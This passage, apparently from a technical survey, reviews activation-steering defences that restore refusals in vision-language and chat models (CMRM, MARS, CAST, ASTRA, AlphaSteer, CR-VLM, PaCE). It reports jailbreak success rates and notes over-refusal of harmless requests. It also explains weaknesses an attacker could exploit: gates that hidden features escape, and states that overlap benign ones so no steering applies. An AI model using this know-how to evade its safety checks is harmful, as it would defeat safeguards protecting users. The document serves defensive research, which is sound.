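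CMRM makes this edit at the last position in every layer. The *sample-level* version computes a new vector for each input, which requires running the model on the request alone and again with a blank picture. The *dataset-level* version computes the differences for many inputs in advance and uses their first principal component. Standard PCA first subtracts the average difference, so this component may not point along the average shift. It also has no natural sign or length, so the implementer must choose both. The sign matters because the paper's last formula subtracts the vector, although its derivation adds it. Subtracting (−3, 4) in the example would move the state further from text.

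### What CMRM changed

The main test set, VLSafe, is the set of malicious requests with harmless pictures described earlier. The second set pairs 330 text jailbreaks with ordinary photographs. Llama-3.1-8B judged the answers, and the unsafe rates were as follows, in percent:

| Model and test set | Image, no correction | Dataset-level CMRM | Sample-level CMRM | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
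| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLSafe | 61.53 | 5.41 | 3.15 | 1.91 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, jailbreaks | 21.52 | 8.33 | 4.55 | 12.73 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, VLSafe | 31.80 | 4.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, jailbreaks | 12.42 | 4.92 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| ShareGPT4V, VLSafe | 57.09 | 1.91 | 1.46 | 4.13 |
| ShareGPT4V, jailbreaks | 19.32 | 3.79 | 1.14 | 10.23 |

The sample-level version reduced the unsafe rate from 61.53% to 3.15%. It also lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on a conversation benchmark from 79.20 to 77.30 and its accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, from 68.03% to 66.14%. Fine-tuning the model on VLGuard reduced the unsafe rate more, to 2.03% or 0.23% depending on the training recipe, and raised the conversation score.

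CMRM does more than cancel the picture's effect, because several of the corrected rates are much lower than the text-only rates in the last column. ShareGPT4V, for example, gave unsafe answers to 10.23% of the jailbreaks when they were presented as text, and to 1.14% when they came with a picture and the correction was applied.

Some of the extra safety may come from confused answers. In one example, a user asks how to hurt people with skis. At α = 0.7, the sample-level version gave a sensible warning about skiing responsibly, but at α = 1 it answered "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean." The dataset-level version gave safety advice at α = 1 and "I am not sure about something" at α = 2. A judge looking for harmful content would probably rate all four answers as safe. Liu and colleagues chose α = 1 for the dataset-level version after trying values from 0.7 to 1.2, and they warn that higher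 values make the model less useful.

The correction also worked best when applied to all 32 layers, which left LLaVA-1.5-7B with an unsafe rate of 4.32% on VLSafe. Editing only layers 5 to 24 left it at 16.94%. A vector computed from VLSafe alone still lowered the model's unsafe rate on the jailbreaks, to 6.06%.

These experiments compare several kinds of images and check general ability. They don't include a random vector of the same length or harmless requests that sound dangerous.

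### Independent tests of the image shift

In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison with random vectors. They averaged the shift that harmless pictures cause and subtracted it at one layer, using jailbreak requests that the model had refused as text. This method is close to CMRM, but the direction they call "CMRM-like" is different and comes from refused and accepted text.

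At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding the jailbreak picture reduced the refusal rate from 100% to 15.9%. Subtracting the average image shift raised it to 61.9%, while subtracting a random direction of the same size left it at 15.9%. Subtracting the image shift worked better than subtracting the random direction in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer tested, so the direction matters, at least for this version of the correction. Accuracy on general image questions barely changed.

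The measured benefit depends heavily on how one counts refusals. The figures above come from searching the start of each answer for stock refusal phrases. When a language model classified the answers instead, it counted 81 to 95% of those produced without the correction as refusals, and the average gain fell from 41 percentage points to 8.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, reran the sample-level version of CMRM and got much worse results than the original paper. On MM-SafetyBench with generated pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate fell from 80.6% to 49.2%. On HADES, a set of harmful requests with matching pictures, it fell only from 77.3% to 73.8%, and on RedTeam2K it rose from 39.3% to 46.2%. The model's accuracy on ScienceQA dropped from 64.0% to 45.2%, a loss of almost 19 points, compared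 with about two in the original paper.

Wei and colleagues tested CMRM as a rival to their own defence, and a different strength or implementation could explain part of the gap. The pictures also differ, since VLSafe uses harmless photographs and HADES uses pictures related to the harm. Whatever the explanation, the small loss of utility in the original paper does not reliably predict the loss in other settings.

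Yin and colleagues also conclude from the audit that the vector mostly represents the presence of an image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average shifts from harmless pictures and from jailbreak pictures pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.949 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The similarity was at least 0.75 in every model and layer tested. The vector is also specific to each model. The directions for LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B were nearly perpendicular, and neither restored refusals in the other model.

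Subtracting everything that a blank picture adds may also remove information the model needs. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) proposes a narrower correction, ShiftDC. It splits the image's shift into a part along a safety direction computed from text and a remainder that carries visual content, and removes only the first part. When Wei and colleagues reran ShiftDC, ScienceQA accuracy stayed at 64.1%, but the HADES attack success rate fell only to 67.2%.

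### Taking a refusal direction from text

ShiftDC relies on the assumption that a direction computed from text keeps its meaning when an image is present. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (June 2026) tests a similar assumption on newer models. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini gave each model 100 malicious instructions and 100 ordinary ones, all as text. They kept the malicious instructions that the model refused and the ordinary ones that it answered. At each layer, they took the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states and scaled it to length 1 to get the refusal direction r̂.

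Their first experiment amplified whatever component a hidden state already had along this direction:

h′ = h + α(h · r̂)r̂

For the state (3, 1) and direction (0.6, 0.8) used earlier, the component is 2.6, and α = 1 doubles it to 5.2. The formula also amplifies negative components, which pushes the model further towards answering those inputs.

The researchers then asked Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B to caption safe and unsafe images from the ViSU dataset, and steered one layer at a time with α = 1. At most layers, steering made the models refuse more of the unsafe images than the safe ones, although no images were used to compute the direction. Refusals of unsafe images peaked at layer 31 in Gemma 3, layer 16 in Qwen3-VL and layer 19 in InternVL 3.5.

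The models also often refused safe images. At layer 10, Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of them. The researchers next chose the layer with the widest gap between safe and unsafe images and raised the steering strength α as high as 3. Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 refused more unsafe images but also more safe ones. Gemma 3 refused fewer safe images than the other two, but its safety was already getting worse at α = 2. Scores on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the MMMU test, also fell at high values of α.

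### Centring the hidden states

In Gemma 3, the hidden states for safe and unsafe images both had a large positive component along the refusal direction. Amplifying that component pushed the model towards refusing both kinds of image, which caused the over-refusal.

D'Incà and colleagues estimate the part that images have in common from pictures filled with random colours, which contain nothing safe or unsafe, and subtract it:

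μ = mean(h, random-colour images)

h_c = h − μ

This is called *centring*. As an invented example, suppose the component along r̂ is 10 for a safe photograph, 12 for an unsafe one and 11 for the average coloured picture. Without centring, α = 1 pushes the safe photograph towards refusal by 10 and the unsafe one by 12. After centring, the components are −1 and 1, so only the unsafe photograph moves towards refusal.

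The researchers measured the effect with a separation score, which is the average cosine similarity between unsafe images and the refusal direction minus the average for safe images. The score was close to zero before centring and rose afterwards in all three models. Part of the rise is arithmetic. Subtracting the same μ from every state leaves the gap between the components unchanged, at 2 in the example, but removing the large shared part makes the states shorter, and cosine similarity divides by their length. Centring therefore moves the zero point along the refusal direction, which determines which images the steering pushes towards refusal, but it adds no information along that direction.

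The complete method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), steers only inputs with a positive centred component and sets the steering strength separately for each input. It edits a single layer, only while the model produces its first token. It chooses that layer without using unsafe images, by combining three scores: how well the refusal direction agrees with one computed from other text, how accurately the layer separates safe text from unsafe text, and how far safe text lies from the refusal side.

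The percentages of ViSU images that each model refused to caption were:

| Model | No steering, unsafe | MARS, safe | MARS, unsafe | Without centring, safe | Without centring, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 1.3 | 43.3 | 4.0 | 26.4 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 7.3 | 68.1 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 | 10.3 | 70.4 | 63.9 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 2.2 | 78.5 | 14.8 | 97.9 |
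| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 0.6 | 51.1 | 5.3 | 66.4 |

Before steering, the models refused at most 0.5% of the safe images. Centring made the largest difference in Molmo2, which refused nearly everything when steered without centring. The two Qwen models, however, refused fewer unsafe images with centring than without it. Centring with eight coloured pictures gave almost the same results as centring with 128.

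MARS also raised refusal rates on types of input not used to find the direction. On HADES pictures with a neutrally worded request, Gemma 3's refusal rate rose from 17.9% to 59.2% and Qwen3-VL's from 62.0% to 98.3%. On unsafe videos, Qwen3-VL's rate rose from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL 3.5's only from 4.7% to 11.9%. LLaVA-1.5-13B's refusal rate rose by about 30 percentage points on both HADES and unsafe ViSU images, even though the model had refused only 33 of the 100 malicious instructions used to compute its direction.

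General ability held up in four of the five main models, but Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU and from 35.6% to 24.5% on MMMU-Pro. The paper calls this modest over-refusal, which understates a loss of more than a fifth of the model's correct answers. The same model refused only 0.6% of the safe ViSU images, so a low refusal rate on easy captions does not rule out a serious side effect.

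Steering every layer along a refusal direction also worked badly, reducing Gemma 3's refusals of unsafe images to 0.8% and its MMMU-Pro score from 26.5% to 17.4%. CMRM also changes every layer but works better. This may be because it moves each layer towards a state the model reaches on ordinary text, while repeated pushes along a refusal direction can produce states the model does not normally reach.

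D'Incà and colleagues tested the method on harmless images, measured its effect on general ability, and removed each of its parts in turn. They did not compare the refusal direction with a random one. However, a random direction is unlikely to produce well-formed refusals that are mostly limited to unsafe images, so the results are still good evidence that something in the text direction carries over to images.

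### Text-derived directions for colour, position and number

Refusal might be a special case, since a refusal can follow any input. There is also evidence that directions from text can affect how a model interprets the image itself. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took a "red" direction from the text-only model Gemma-2-9B and added it to the visual tokens of a plain yellow-orange picture in PaliGemma2-10B, a VLM built on that model. As the strength increased, the most likely colour word changed from yellow-orange to orange, and then to red beyond a strength of 75.

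For a more practical test, they wrote 20 sentences for each of four concepts. One sentence for counting was "There are three apples in the basket." For each concept, they averaged the hidden states of the words that expressed it, such as "three", and subtracted the average for the other words in the same sentences. They then added the result to the hidden states of three VLMs built on the same language models.

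The spatial vector raised PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy on questions about where objects are from 76.0% to 83.3%. The counting vector raised Idefics3-8B's accuracy on pictures of simple geometric objects from 59.8% to 94.0%. Across five datasets not used to choose the layer and strength, the average gain was 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the best text prompt.

Gan and colleagues took their vectors from text, but chose the layer and strength using 500 to 600 labeled image questions per task. They used another 25 to 50 from each new dataset to decide which tokens to steer. MARS chose its layer using only text and colored pictures.

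It is also unclear how specific the vectors are. A vector for attributes such as "red" and "beautiful" also improved answers about spatial relations. The researchers suggest that recognizing attributes better might help the model find the objects in question, but a search over many layers and strengths might also find a setting where an unrelated vector helps. They used prompting as their baseline, but ruling this out would take random vectors put through the same search. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues did include a random control for safety, and found that a verdict direction from text changed answers about images more than a random direction of the same length.

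### Whether the corrections isolate harmfulness

CMRM can restore refusals without representing harm. Its vector is the difference between the hidden states for the same request with and without a blank picture, so the request's harmfulness cancels out. The correction makes an input's hidden state more like that of text alone, and the language model's existing safety training can then respond to the harmful words. This suits VLSafe, where the request is harmful by itself. Some MM-SafetyBench inputs put the harmful phrase only in the picture. Their text is a harmless question, so moving towards the text-only state adds nothing harmful for the safety training to respond to.

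The MARS direction contrasts malicious instructions that the model refused with ordinary ones that it answered. The two sets differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so the direction could represent either or a mixture. In the ViSU results, the centred component differs between safe and unsafe images, but this doesn't establish that steering makes the model judge an image as more harmful, because making it more likely to refuse would give the same scores.

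Researchers disagree about whether an image disrupts a model's recognition of danger or its refusal. According to *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, images push hidden states towards the side that the model associates with safe requests, so the model underestimates the danger. Wei and colleagues argue that the model still recognizes the danger but fails to refuse. They point out that much of the evidence for misperception comes from requests whose harmful words had been moved into a picture, which changes the text as well as adding an image.

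Their own experiments keep the harmful text. In the hidden states of three VLMs, they could distinguish harmless inputs, harmful inputs the model refused, and harmful inputs it answered. They computed a direction from the two harmful groups only. Removing the image's shift along that direction when it was large enough cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate on HADES from 77.3% to 12.2%. Adding the direction to the hidden states of harmful inputs the model had refused made it answer 67.7% to 80.1% of those inputs.

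Both groups in that comparison are harmful, so a direction can control refusal without separating harmful requests from harmless ones. The groups might still differ in how harmful the model considers them, in which case the misperception account could still be partly right. Wei and colleagues also cite warnings in the answers as a sign that the model recognized the danger. This evidence is weaker because their list of warning phrases includes "please note that" and "it is essential to", which are common in harmless instructions.

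One could test the two accounts by asking the model to rate how harmful a request is, with and without the image, before and after a correction. The correction should raise the rating along with the refusal rate if the image had hidden the danger from the model, but should hardly change the rating if the model had recognized the danger all along. The main results for CMRM and MARS are counts of unsafe answers and refusals, which would improve in either case.

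Models can also refuse harmless questions, for example when a photograph doesn't show what the user is asking about. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) computes a refusal direction from such questions and compares it with random directions and with directions computed after shuffling the "refused" and "answered" labels. Shuffling the labels is a stricter control because it uses the same hidden states and removes only their connection to refusal. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) lists further reasons for caution from earlier work, including directions that identify a concept well but steer poorly, and some that have no effect on the model's behaviour.

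## Deciding which inputs to steer and how strongly

Arditi and colleagues found that adding a refusal vector to every input makes a model refuse harmless requests too. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in seven text-only chat models. Without steering, Qwen 1.5 1.8B refused 45.8% of harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. With the vector added to every input, it refused all the harmful prompts but also 96.4% of the harmless ones, including a request to name two countries that use the euro.

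MARS reduces this problem by steering only inputs that lie on the refusal side of an average image. Other methods use a threshold, a variable strength, a separate vector for each input, or a learned map that has almost no effect on ordinary inputs. All of these methods must detect some feature of the input that calls for steering. An attack that hides that feature can also escape the steering, so testing on unfamiliar attacks matters even more for these methods than for a fixed vector.

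### Testing a condition before steering

Lee and colleagues' method, conditional activation steering (CAST), uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v pushes the model towards refusal. The condition vector c is supposed to reveal whether a prompt belongs to some class, such as harmful requests. The rule is

h′ = h + f(s) · α · v, with s = cos(h, the part of h along c)

where f(s) is 1 if s is on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. The model checks the condition once, while processing the prompt. If the prompt meets it, the model adds v for every token of the answer.

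To find v, Lee and colleagues combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 pairs of opening words, each pair containing one refusal ("Sorry I can't") and one agreement to comply ("Sure! Let me"). For c, they used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts covering 45 kinds of harm, and an equal number of harmless instructions. Each vector is the first principal component of the resulting hidden states. They then searched for the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that gave the best F1 score, which balances missed harmful prompts against harmless ones flagged by mistake.

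On 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones, four of the models refused the following percentages:

| Model | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
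| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 46.0 | 1.8 |

The gate kept most of the gain on harmful prompts and removed nearly all the unwanted refusals, but it may not detect harmfulness itself. In Hermes 2 Pro, the rule found by the search was to steer when s was *below* 0.048. Leaving aside a nonlinear adjustment in the implementation, s is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. A low value therefore means only that h is nearly perpendicular to c, which could be true of many inputs unrelated to harm.

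*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a failure of this kind in a comparison of CAST with its own method. With CAST, three language models scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the problems had values of s below the threshold, so CAST made the model refuse them. An F1 score computed on known harmful and harmless prompts, which *PatchBench* (2026) also uses to set CAST's gate, does not measure errors on kinds of input missing from those prompts.

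The gate can also miss inputs that need steering. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that CAST often left steering off in tests on toxic text, which limited how much toxicity it could remove. Raising α doesn't help with these inputs, because α has no effect when f(s) is 0.

To test CAST on unfamiliar topics, Lee and colleagues reversed the comparison so that a model would answer only one kind of question, such as health questions, and refuse everything else. The models also refused questions on four topics absent from the training data, including gambling and malware. This worked better when the permitted topic was very different from the others. Lee and colleagues didn't include jailbreaks in their main experiments. Sheng and colleagues later tested some and found that Qwen2.5-7B resisted one of them 25% of the time, both with CAST and without steering.

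### Setting the strength from the input

Steering can vary in strength rather than being all or nothing. *Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024; presented at CVPR 2025) introduces ASTRA, a method that does this for VLMs. ASTRA derives its steering direction from attacks on 16 photographs. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the pixels until the images made harmful answers more likely, a technique called projected gradient descent (PGD).

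To find which parts of a picture caused the jailbreak, they masked random sets of visual tokens 96 times and recorded how likely the model was to begin its answer with "Sure". They fitted a linear model to these results to estimate each token's influence. They then took the hidden state for the whole picture and subtracted the hidden state produced when the 15 most influential tokens were masked. The average of these differences is the harmful direction v.

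While the model writes its answer, ASTRA changes the hidden state at one layer:

h′ = h − α · max(‖h‖ · cos(h − h₀, v), 0) · v/‖v‖

Here h₀ is the average state from 21 ordinary photographs with the question "What is the image about?" It serves the same purpose as the coloured pictures in MARS.

As an invented example, let v = (1, 0), h₀ = (4, 3) and α = 0.5. An altered picture gives h = (8, 6), so h − h₀ = (4, 3), whose cosine with v is 0.8. The length of h is 10, so ASTRA subtracts 0.5 × 10 × 0.8 = 4 along v and leaves (4, 6). A harmless picture gives h = (3, 4), so h − h₀ = (−1, 1). Its cosine with v is negative, so ASTRA leaves h unchanged.

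The attack success rates without and with ASTRA were as follows, in percent:

| Attack | MiniGPT-4 13B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD pictures | 44.55 → 9.09 | 51.82 → 4.55 | 67.27 → 6.06 |
| MM-SafetyBench, harmful phrase in a generated picture | 43.25 → 8.75 | 55.00 → 25.00 | 61.25 → 40.00 |
| GCG, an optimized string added to the text | 58.18 → 9.09 | 92.73 → 14.55 | 81.82 → 30.91 |
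| PGD pictures from an attacker who knows the defence | 44.55 → 13.64 | 51.82 → 30.00 | 67.27 → 58.16 |

Wang and colleagues did not use the attacks in the MM-SafetyBench and GCG rows to find v or to set α. ASTRA made both types of attack succeed less often in all three models, which is fairly strong evidence that v is not specific to one way of altering pixels. However, the MM-SafetyBench test had only 80 items, and two in five of these attacks still succeeded in Qwen2-VL.

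For the last row, the attacker had the model's weights, v, h₀ and α, and optimized new images against the defended model. Wang and colleagues describe the protection as robust in most cases. That description fits MiniGPT-4, but Qwen2-VL lost most of its protection.

They also changed parts of the method in Qwen2-VL. With random noise in place of v, 64.55% of the PGD attacks succeeded, almost as many as with no defence. The success rate was 50.00% when they omitted h₀ from the strength calculation, and 46.82% when they computed v from the whole picture instead of the 15 chosen tokens. So ASTRA's low success rate of 6.06% for attacks depends on both the direction and the way it sets the strength. ASTRA had little effect on general benchmarks; the largest reported loss was about two points, for LLaVA-1.5.

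### Predicting a different vector for each input

CAST and ASTRA vary whether or how much they steer, but each applies the same direction to every input it steers. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, argue that the direction should vary too, because safe answers take different forms. A model should decline a request for help with a crime but can respond to a question about investments by recommending a financial adviser.

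Their method, L2S, starts from pairs of written completions. For each training input X, the researchers append one text that shows the desired behaviour and one that shows the undesired behaviour. They run the model on both versions and subtract the hidden states at the last token:

z(X) = h(X with the desired text) − h(X with the undesired text)

The texts describe requests about illegal activities as either harmful or safe. They describe legal, financial and health questions as suited to either a human expert or an AI.

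z(X) can't be computed directly for a new request, because someone would first have to know which pair of texts suited it. Parekh and colleagues trained a small two-layer network g to predict z(X) from the hidden state at the end of the request, by minimizing the squared error. In the safety experiments on LLaVA-1.5, g takes that state from layer 30, and the method adds α · g to the hidden state at layer 15 for each token of the answer. A later layer can be used to steer an earlier one because the model processes the whole request before it starts to answer.

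A steering vector predicted from the hidden state can be tailored to the kind of request only to the extent that the hidden state distinguishes one kind from another. Suppose two kinds of request are equally common and require the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4). If their hidden states are the same, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is (2, 2) for both, which is the single averaged vector that the method was meant to replace.

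Parekh and colleagues tested L2S on 1,531 MM-SafetyBench inputs, each with a harmful or sensitive phrase written at the bottom of a generated picture. Baselines included steering with the averaged vector and with random vectors of the same length. The researchers used a safety classifier to rate how harmful the answers were, and counted referrals to experts by searching for set phrases. They report that L2S outperformed fixed-vector steering.

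This experiment did not test the safety version of L2S on a new type of attack. The inputs were split at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, so the test pictures had the same format and came from the same 12 scenarios as the training pictures. L2S adapts the vector to the input, but the training inputs included no everyday requests, such as a question about a holiday photograph, from which g could have learned to predict a vector close to zero.

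### A map that leaves benign states unchanged

AlphaSteer builds this requirement into its mathematics. Like CAST, it has been tested by its developers on text-only models. The vector it adds is a matrix Δ times the hidden state:

h′ = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues want Δh to be zero for benign prompts and equal to a refusal vector r for harmful ones. Let the columns of a matrix H_b be hidden states from benign prompts. The first condition is then

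ΔH_b = 0

The directions orthogonal to every benign state form the null space of H_b. To find it, Sheng and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ and keep those whose eigenvalues are zero. These eigenvectors give a projector P, a matrix that keeps the part of a state in the null space and discards the rest. Setting Δ = MP satisfies the first condition for any matrix M, because PH_b = 0.

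They then choose M so that harmful states, the columns of H_m, produce the refusal vector as nearly as possible:

minimize ‖MPH_m − R‖² + β‖MP‖²

Every column of R is r, and the second term keeps the matrix from overfitting the training prompts. The solution has an exact formula, so the method needs no iterative training. Computing the solution took 90 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 20 minutes for fine-tuning on the same amount of data.

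In two dimensions, suppose all benign states lie along (1, 0). The null space is then the line along (0, 1), and P sets the first coordinate to zero:

P(3, 0) = (0, 0)

P(1, 2) = (0, 2)

Steering leaves the benign state (3, 0) unchanged at any strength λ. For the harmful state (1, 2), suppose M maps (0, 2) to r = (−2, 4). At λ = 0.5, the harmful state becomes (1, 2) + 0.5 × (−2, 4) = (0, 4).

Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 benign prompts and 2,000 malicious ones for the real computation. For the main test, they applied seven jailbreak methods to 100 harmful questions. Defence success is the percentage of jailbreaks the model rejected. The utility score averages results on safe XSTest prompts, general instructions and two sets of mathematics problems.

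| Model | Defence, no steering | Defence, r always added | Defence, AlphaSteer | Utility, no steering | Utility, r always added | Utility, AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.00 | 100.00 | 91.93 | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.57 | 100.00 | 97.29 | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.69 | 99.37 | 98.20 | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer protected the models nearly as well as the fixed vector, with almost none of its side effects. Its weakest result was 63%, for Llama against Cipher, an attack that disguises requests in code.

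Sheng and colleagues excluded all seven attack methods and the test questions from the training data, so the test used unfamiliar attacks. The training data did include other jailbreaks, however, with 1,000 malicious prompts taken from JailBreakV-28K. When an attacker who knew the method used 200 steps to optimize a string against it, Llama still rejected 95.5% of the attacks with steering, compared with 57.5% without it.

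The strength needs to be set carefully, however. Under another attack, which reverses the characters in a request, Llama rejected 99% of requests at the chosen λ of 0.5, 49% at 0.45 and only 2% at 0.4.

### When harmful and benign states overlap

The null-space constraint prevents steering of benign states, but also of any harmful state that lies among them. In the two-dimensional example, a jailbreak with the state (2, 0) gives P(2, 0) = (0, 0), so no value of λ will make the model refuse it. A jailbreak at (5, 0.1) has the projection (0, 0.1), so it is steered only a twentieth as strongly as a state whose projection is (0, 2).

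AlphaSteer can also wrongly push unusual benign requests towards refusal. If a benign request has the state (1, 1), its projection is (0, 1), and AlphaSteer pushes it half as far towards refusal as the harmful state (1, 2). Adding that request to H_b would prevent this, but benign states would then span the whole plane, so P would be zero and AlphaSteer could not steer any request.

Real hidden states come close to this last case, since thousands of varied prompts have some component in almost every direction. Few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest 60% as zero, which makes the guarantee for benign prompts approximate. Treating only 10% as zero lowered Llama's defence success to 81.80%, with a utility score of 67.4. Treating 99% as zero raised defence success to 98.80%, but utility fell to 42.1.

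The choice of benign examples matters as much. When Sheng and colleagues cut their number from 14,000 to 3,000, the share of safe XSTest prompts that Llama answered fell from 91.2% to 58%. Removing all the mathematics examples from the full set did little harm, because the remaining prompts covered 92% of the squared length of the mathematics states. A VLM would presumably need benign examples with images, because otherwise the shift an image causes could fall outside the protected space and trigger steering.

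A linear map also can't separate states that differ only in length. If a benign state is (1, 0) and a harmful one is (3, 0), a map that protects the first also protects the second. CAST can't separate them either, because cosine similarity ignores length. ASTRA could separate them with h₀ = (2, 0) and v = (1, 0), since only the harmful state lies on the positive side of h₀. None of these rules is best for every arrangement of hidden states.

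### Letting an operator choose what to refuse

Which requests a model should refuse can depend on who runs it and where. A company might want a VLM that answers questions only about its products, and a question about trading bitcoin might be acceptable in one country but not in another. *Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for such cases, called CR-VLM. The operator supplies examples of requests the model should answer, called in-scope, and requests it should refuse, called out-of-scope.

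A VLM with little safety training may ignore an instruction to refuse, so comparing its states with and without that instruction may not reveal a refusal direction. Yang and colleagues instead append a fixed refusal such as "Sorry," to each out-of-scope request and run the model on the result. The vector s is the mean state with the refusal minus the mean state without it. The target for a state h is h + λs if the request is out of scope and h otherwise.

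A small network then learns to reach these targets from the original hidden state:

h′ = h + α · p · Δ(h)

It computes the change Δ(h) and the gate p, a number between 0 and 1 that training pushes towards 0 for in-scope requests. Another training term penalizes similarity between the average changes for the two groups. A further term compares the predicted change with one computed from images alone, to make the refusal depend on the image as well as the text.

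Yang and colleagues used school and college subjects as scopes, with questions from ScienceQA and MMMU. For each scope they trained on 200 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope questions and tested on the same number of new ones. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, people who checked the answers counted these percentages of refusals:

| Subject to answer | CR-VLM, out-of-scope | CR-VLM, in-scope | Fine-tuning, out-of-scope | Fine-tuning, in-scope |
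|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (ScienceQA) | 95.0 | 0.5 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Physics (ScienceQA) | 99.5 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Geography (ScienceQA) | 93.0 | 0.0 | 64.0 | 0.0 |
| Mathematics (MMMU) | 97.0 | 9.5 | 23.5 | 2.0 |
| Art theory (MMMU) | 97.5 | 1.5 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| Geography (MMMU) | 93.0 | 4.0 | 32.5 | 1.0 |

Stating the scope in the system prompt hardly worked on ScienceQA, where none of the four VLMs tested refused more than 2.5% of the out-of-scope questions. Fine-tuning did better in some other models. After fine-tuning for art theory, InstructBLIP refused 98.0% of out-of-scope questions, but also 46.5% of the in-scope art questions. With CR-VLM, it refused 85.0% and 2.5%, respectively.

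The gate alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent refusals of in-scope questions. When Yang and colleagues removed the term that keeps the two average changes apart, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 80.5% to 100% of these questions, depending on the subject.

It is unclear whether the learned gate is better than CAST's simple threshold, because the comparison doesn't include CAST. Yang and colleagues argue that CAST would get too weak a signal from a VLM with little safety training, and they say CAST's refusal vector comes from a system prompt. But Lee and colleagues also computed that vector from appended refusals, so this objection is weak.

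CR-VLM's experiments included no jailbreaks or harmful requests, so they did not test unseen attack types. Physics and biology questions usually differ clearly in wording and pictures, whereas a user trying to get around an operator's rule would disguise the request. Yang and colleagues also tested only one rule at a time and left combinations to later work.

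## Editing hidden states with a dictionary of named concepts

Most of the methods so far add or remove one direction, whatever else the hidden state contains. This can damage harmless content, because the directions for different concepts usually overlap. With a dictionary of many named directions, a method can instead write the hidden state as a sum of concepts and subtract only the unwanted ones.

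### Splitting a hidden state into concepts

Suppose harm has the direction (1, 0) and a benign concept, such as cooking, has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A request that contains one unit of each has the state

(1.6, 0.8) = 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8)

Projecting out harm removes the whole component along (1, 0), which is 1.6, and leaves (0, 0.8). But 0.6 of that component came from cooking, so the edit also removes part of the benign concept. Subtracting only the harm term leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is the vector for cooking.

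Subtracting a fixed amount of harm would work only for requests that happened to contain exactly that amount.

Subtracting only the unwanted terms is called *oblique projection*. It works only if the dictionary also includes the benign directions. If harm were the only entry, the best fit would give it a coefficient of 1.6, and the edit would be the same as ordinary removal.

Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *PaCE*, applied oblique projection to text-only language models. Their dictionary has 40,000 concept directions, one for each of the most frequent words in a standard collection of English texts. They computed each direction from about 30 short scenarios that GPT-4 wrote for the word. For each task, GPT-4 also sorted the concepts into benign and undesirable.

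With so many directions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same hidden state h as a sum. PaCE chooses one by *sparse coding*, which looks for a good approximation that uses few concepts:

minimize ½‖h − Dc‖² + α(τ‖c‖₁ + ½(1 − τ)‖c‖²)

The columns of D are the concept directions, and c holds their coefficients. The first term is the approximation error. The second, ‖c‖₁, is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and penalizing it sets most of them to zero. The last term keeps the solution stable when some directions are nearly parallel. PaCE then subtracts the components for undesirable concepts and keeps everything else, including the part of h not captured by the dictionary, which may carry information such as grammar.

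The sparsest description of a state can miss the harm in it. Suppose the dictionary in the example also has an entry for cutlery, with the direction (0.894, 0.447). The state (1.6, 0.8) is then about 1.79 times that entry alone. This description lowers the sum of the coefficients from 2 to 1.79, so a method that penalizes only that sum would choose it. Harm would get a coefficient of zero, and if the cutlery entry counts as benign, the edit would remove nothing. A larger dictionary covers more concepts, but it also allows more ways to describe a harmful state without a harmful entry.

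### Sparse autoencoders

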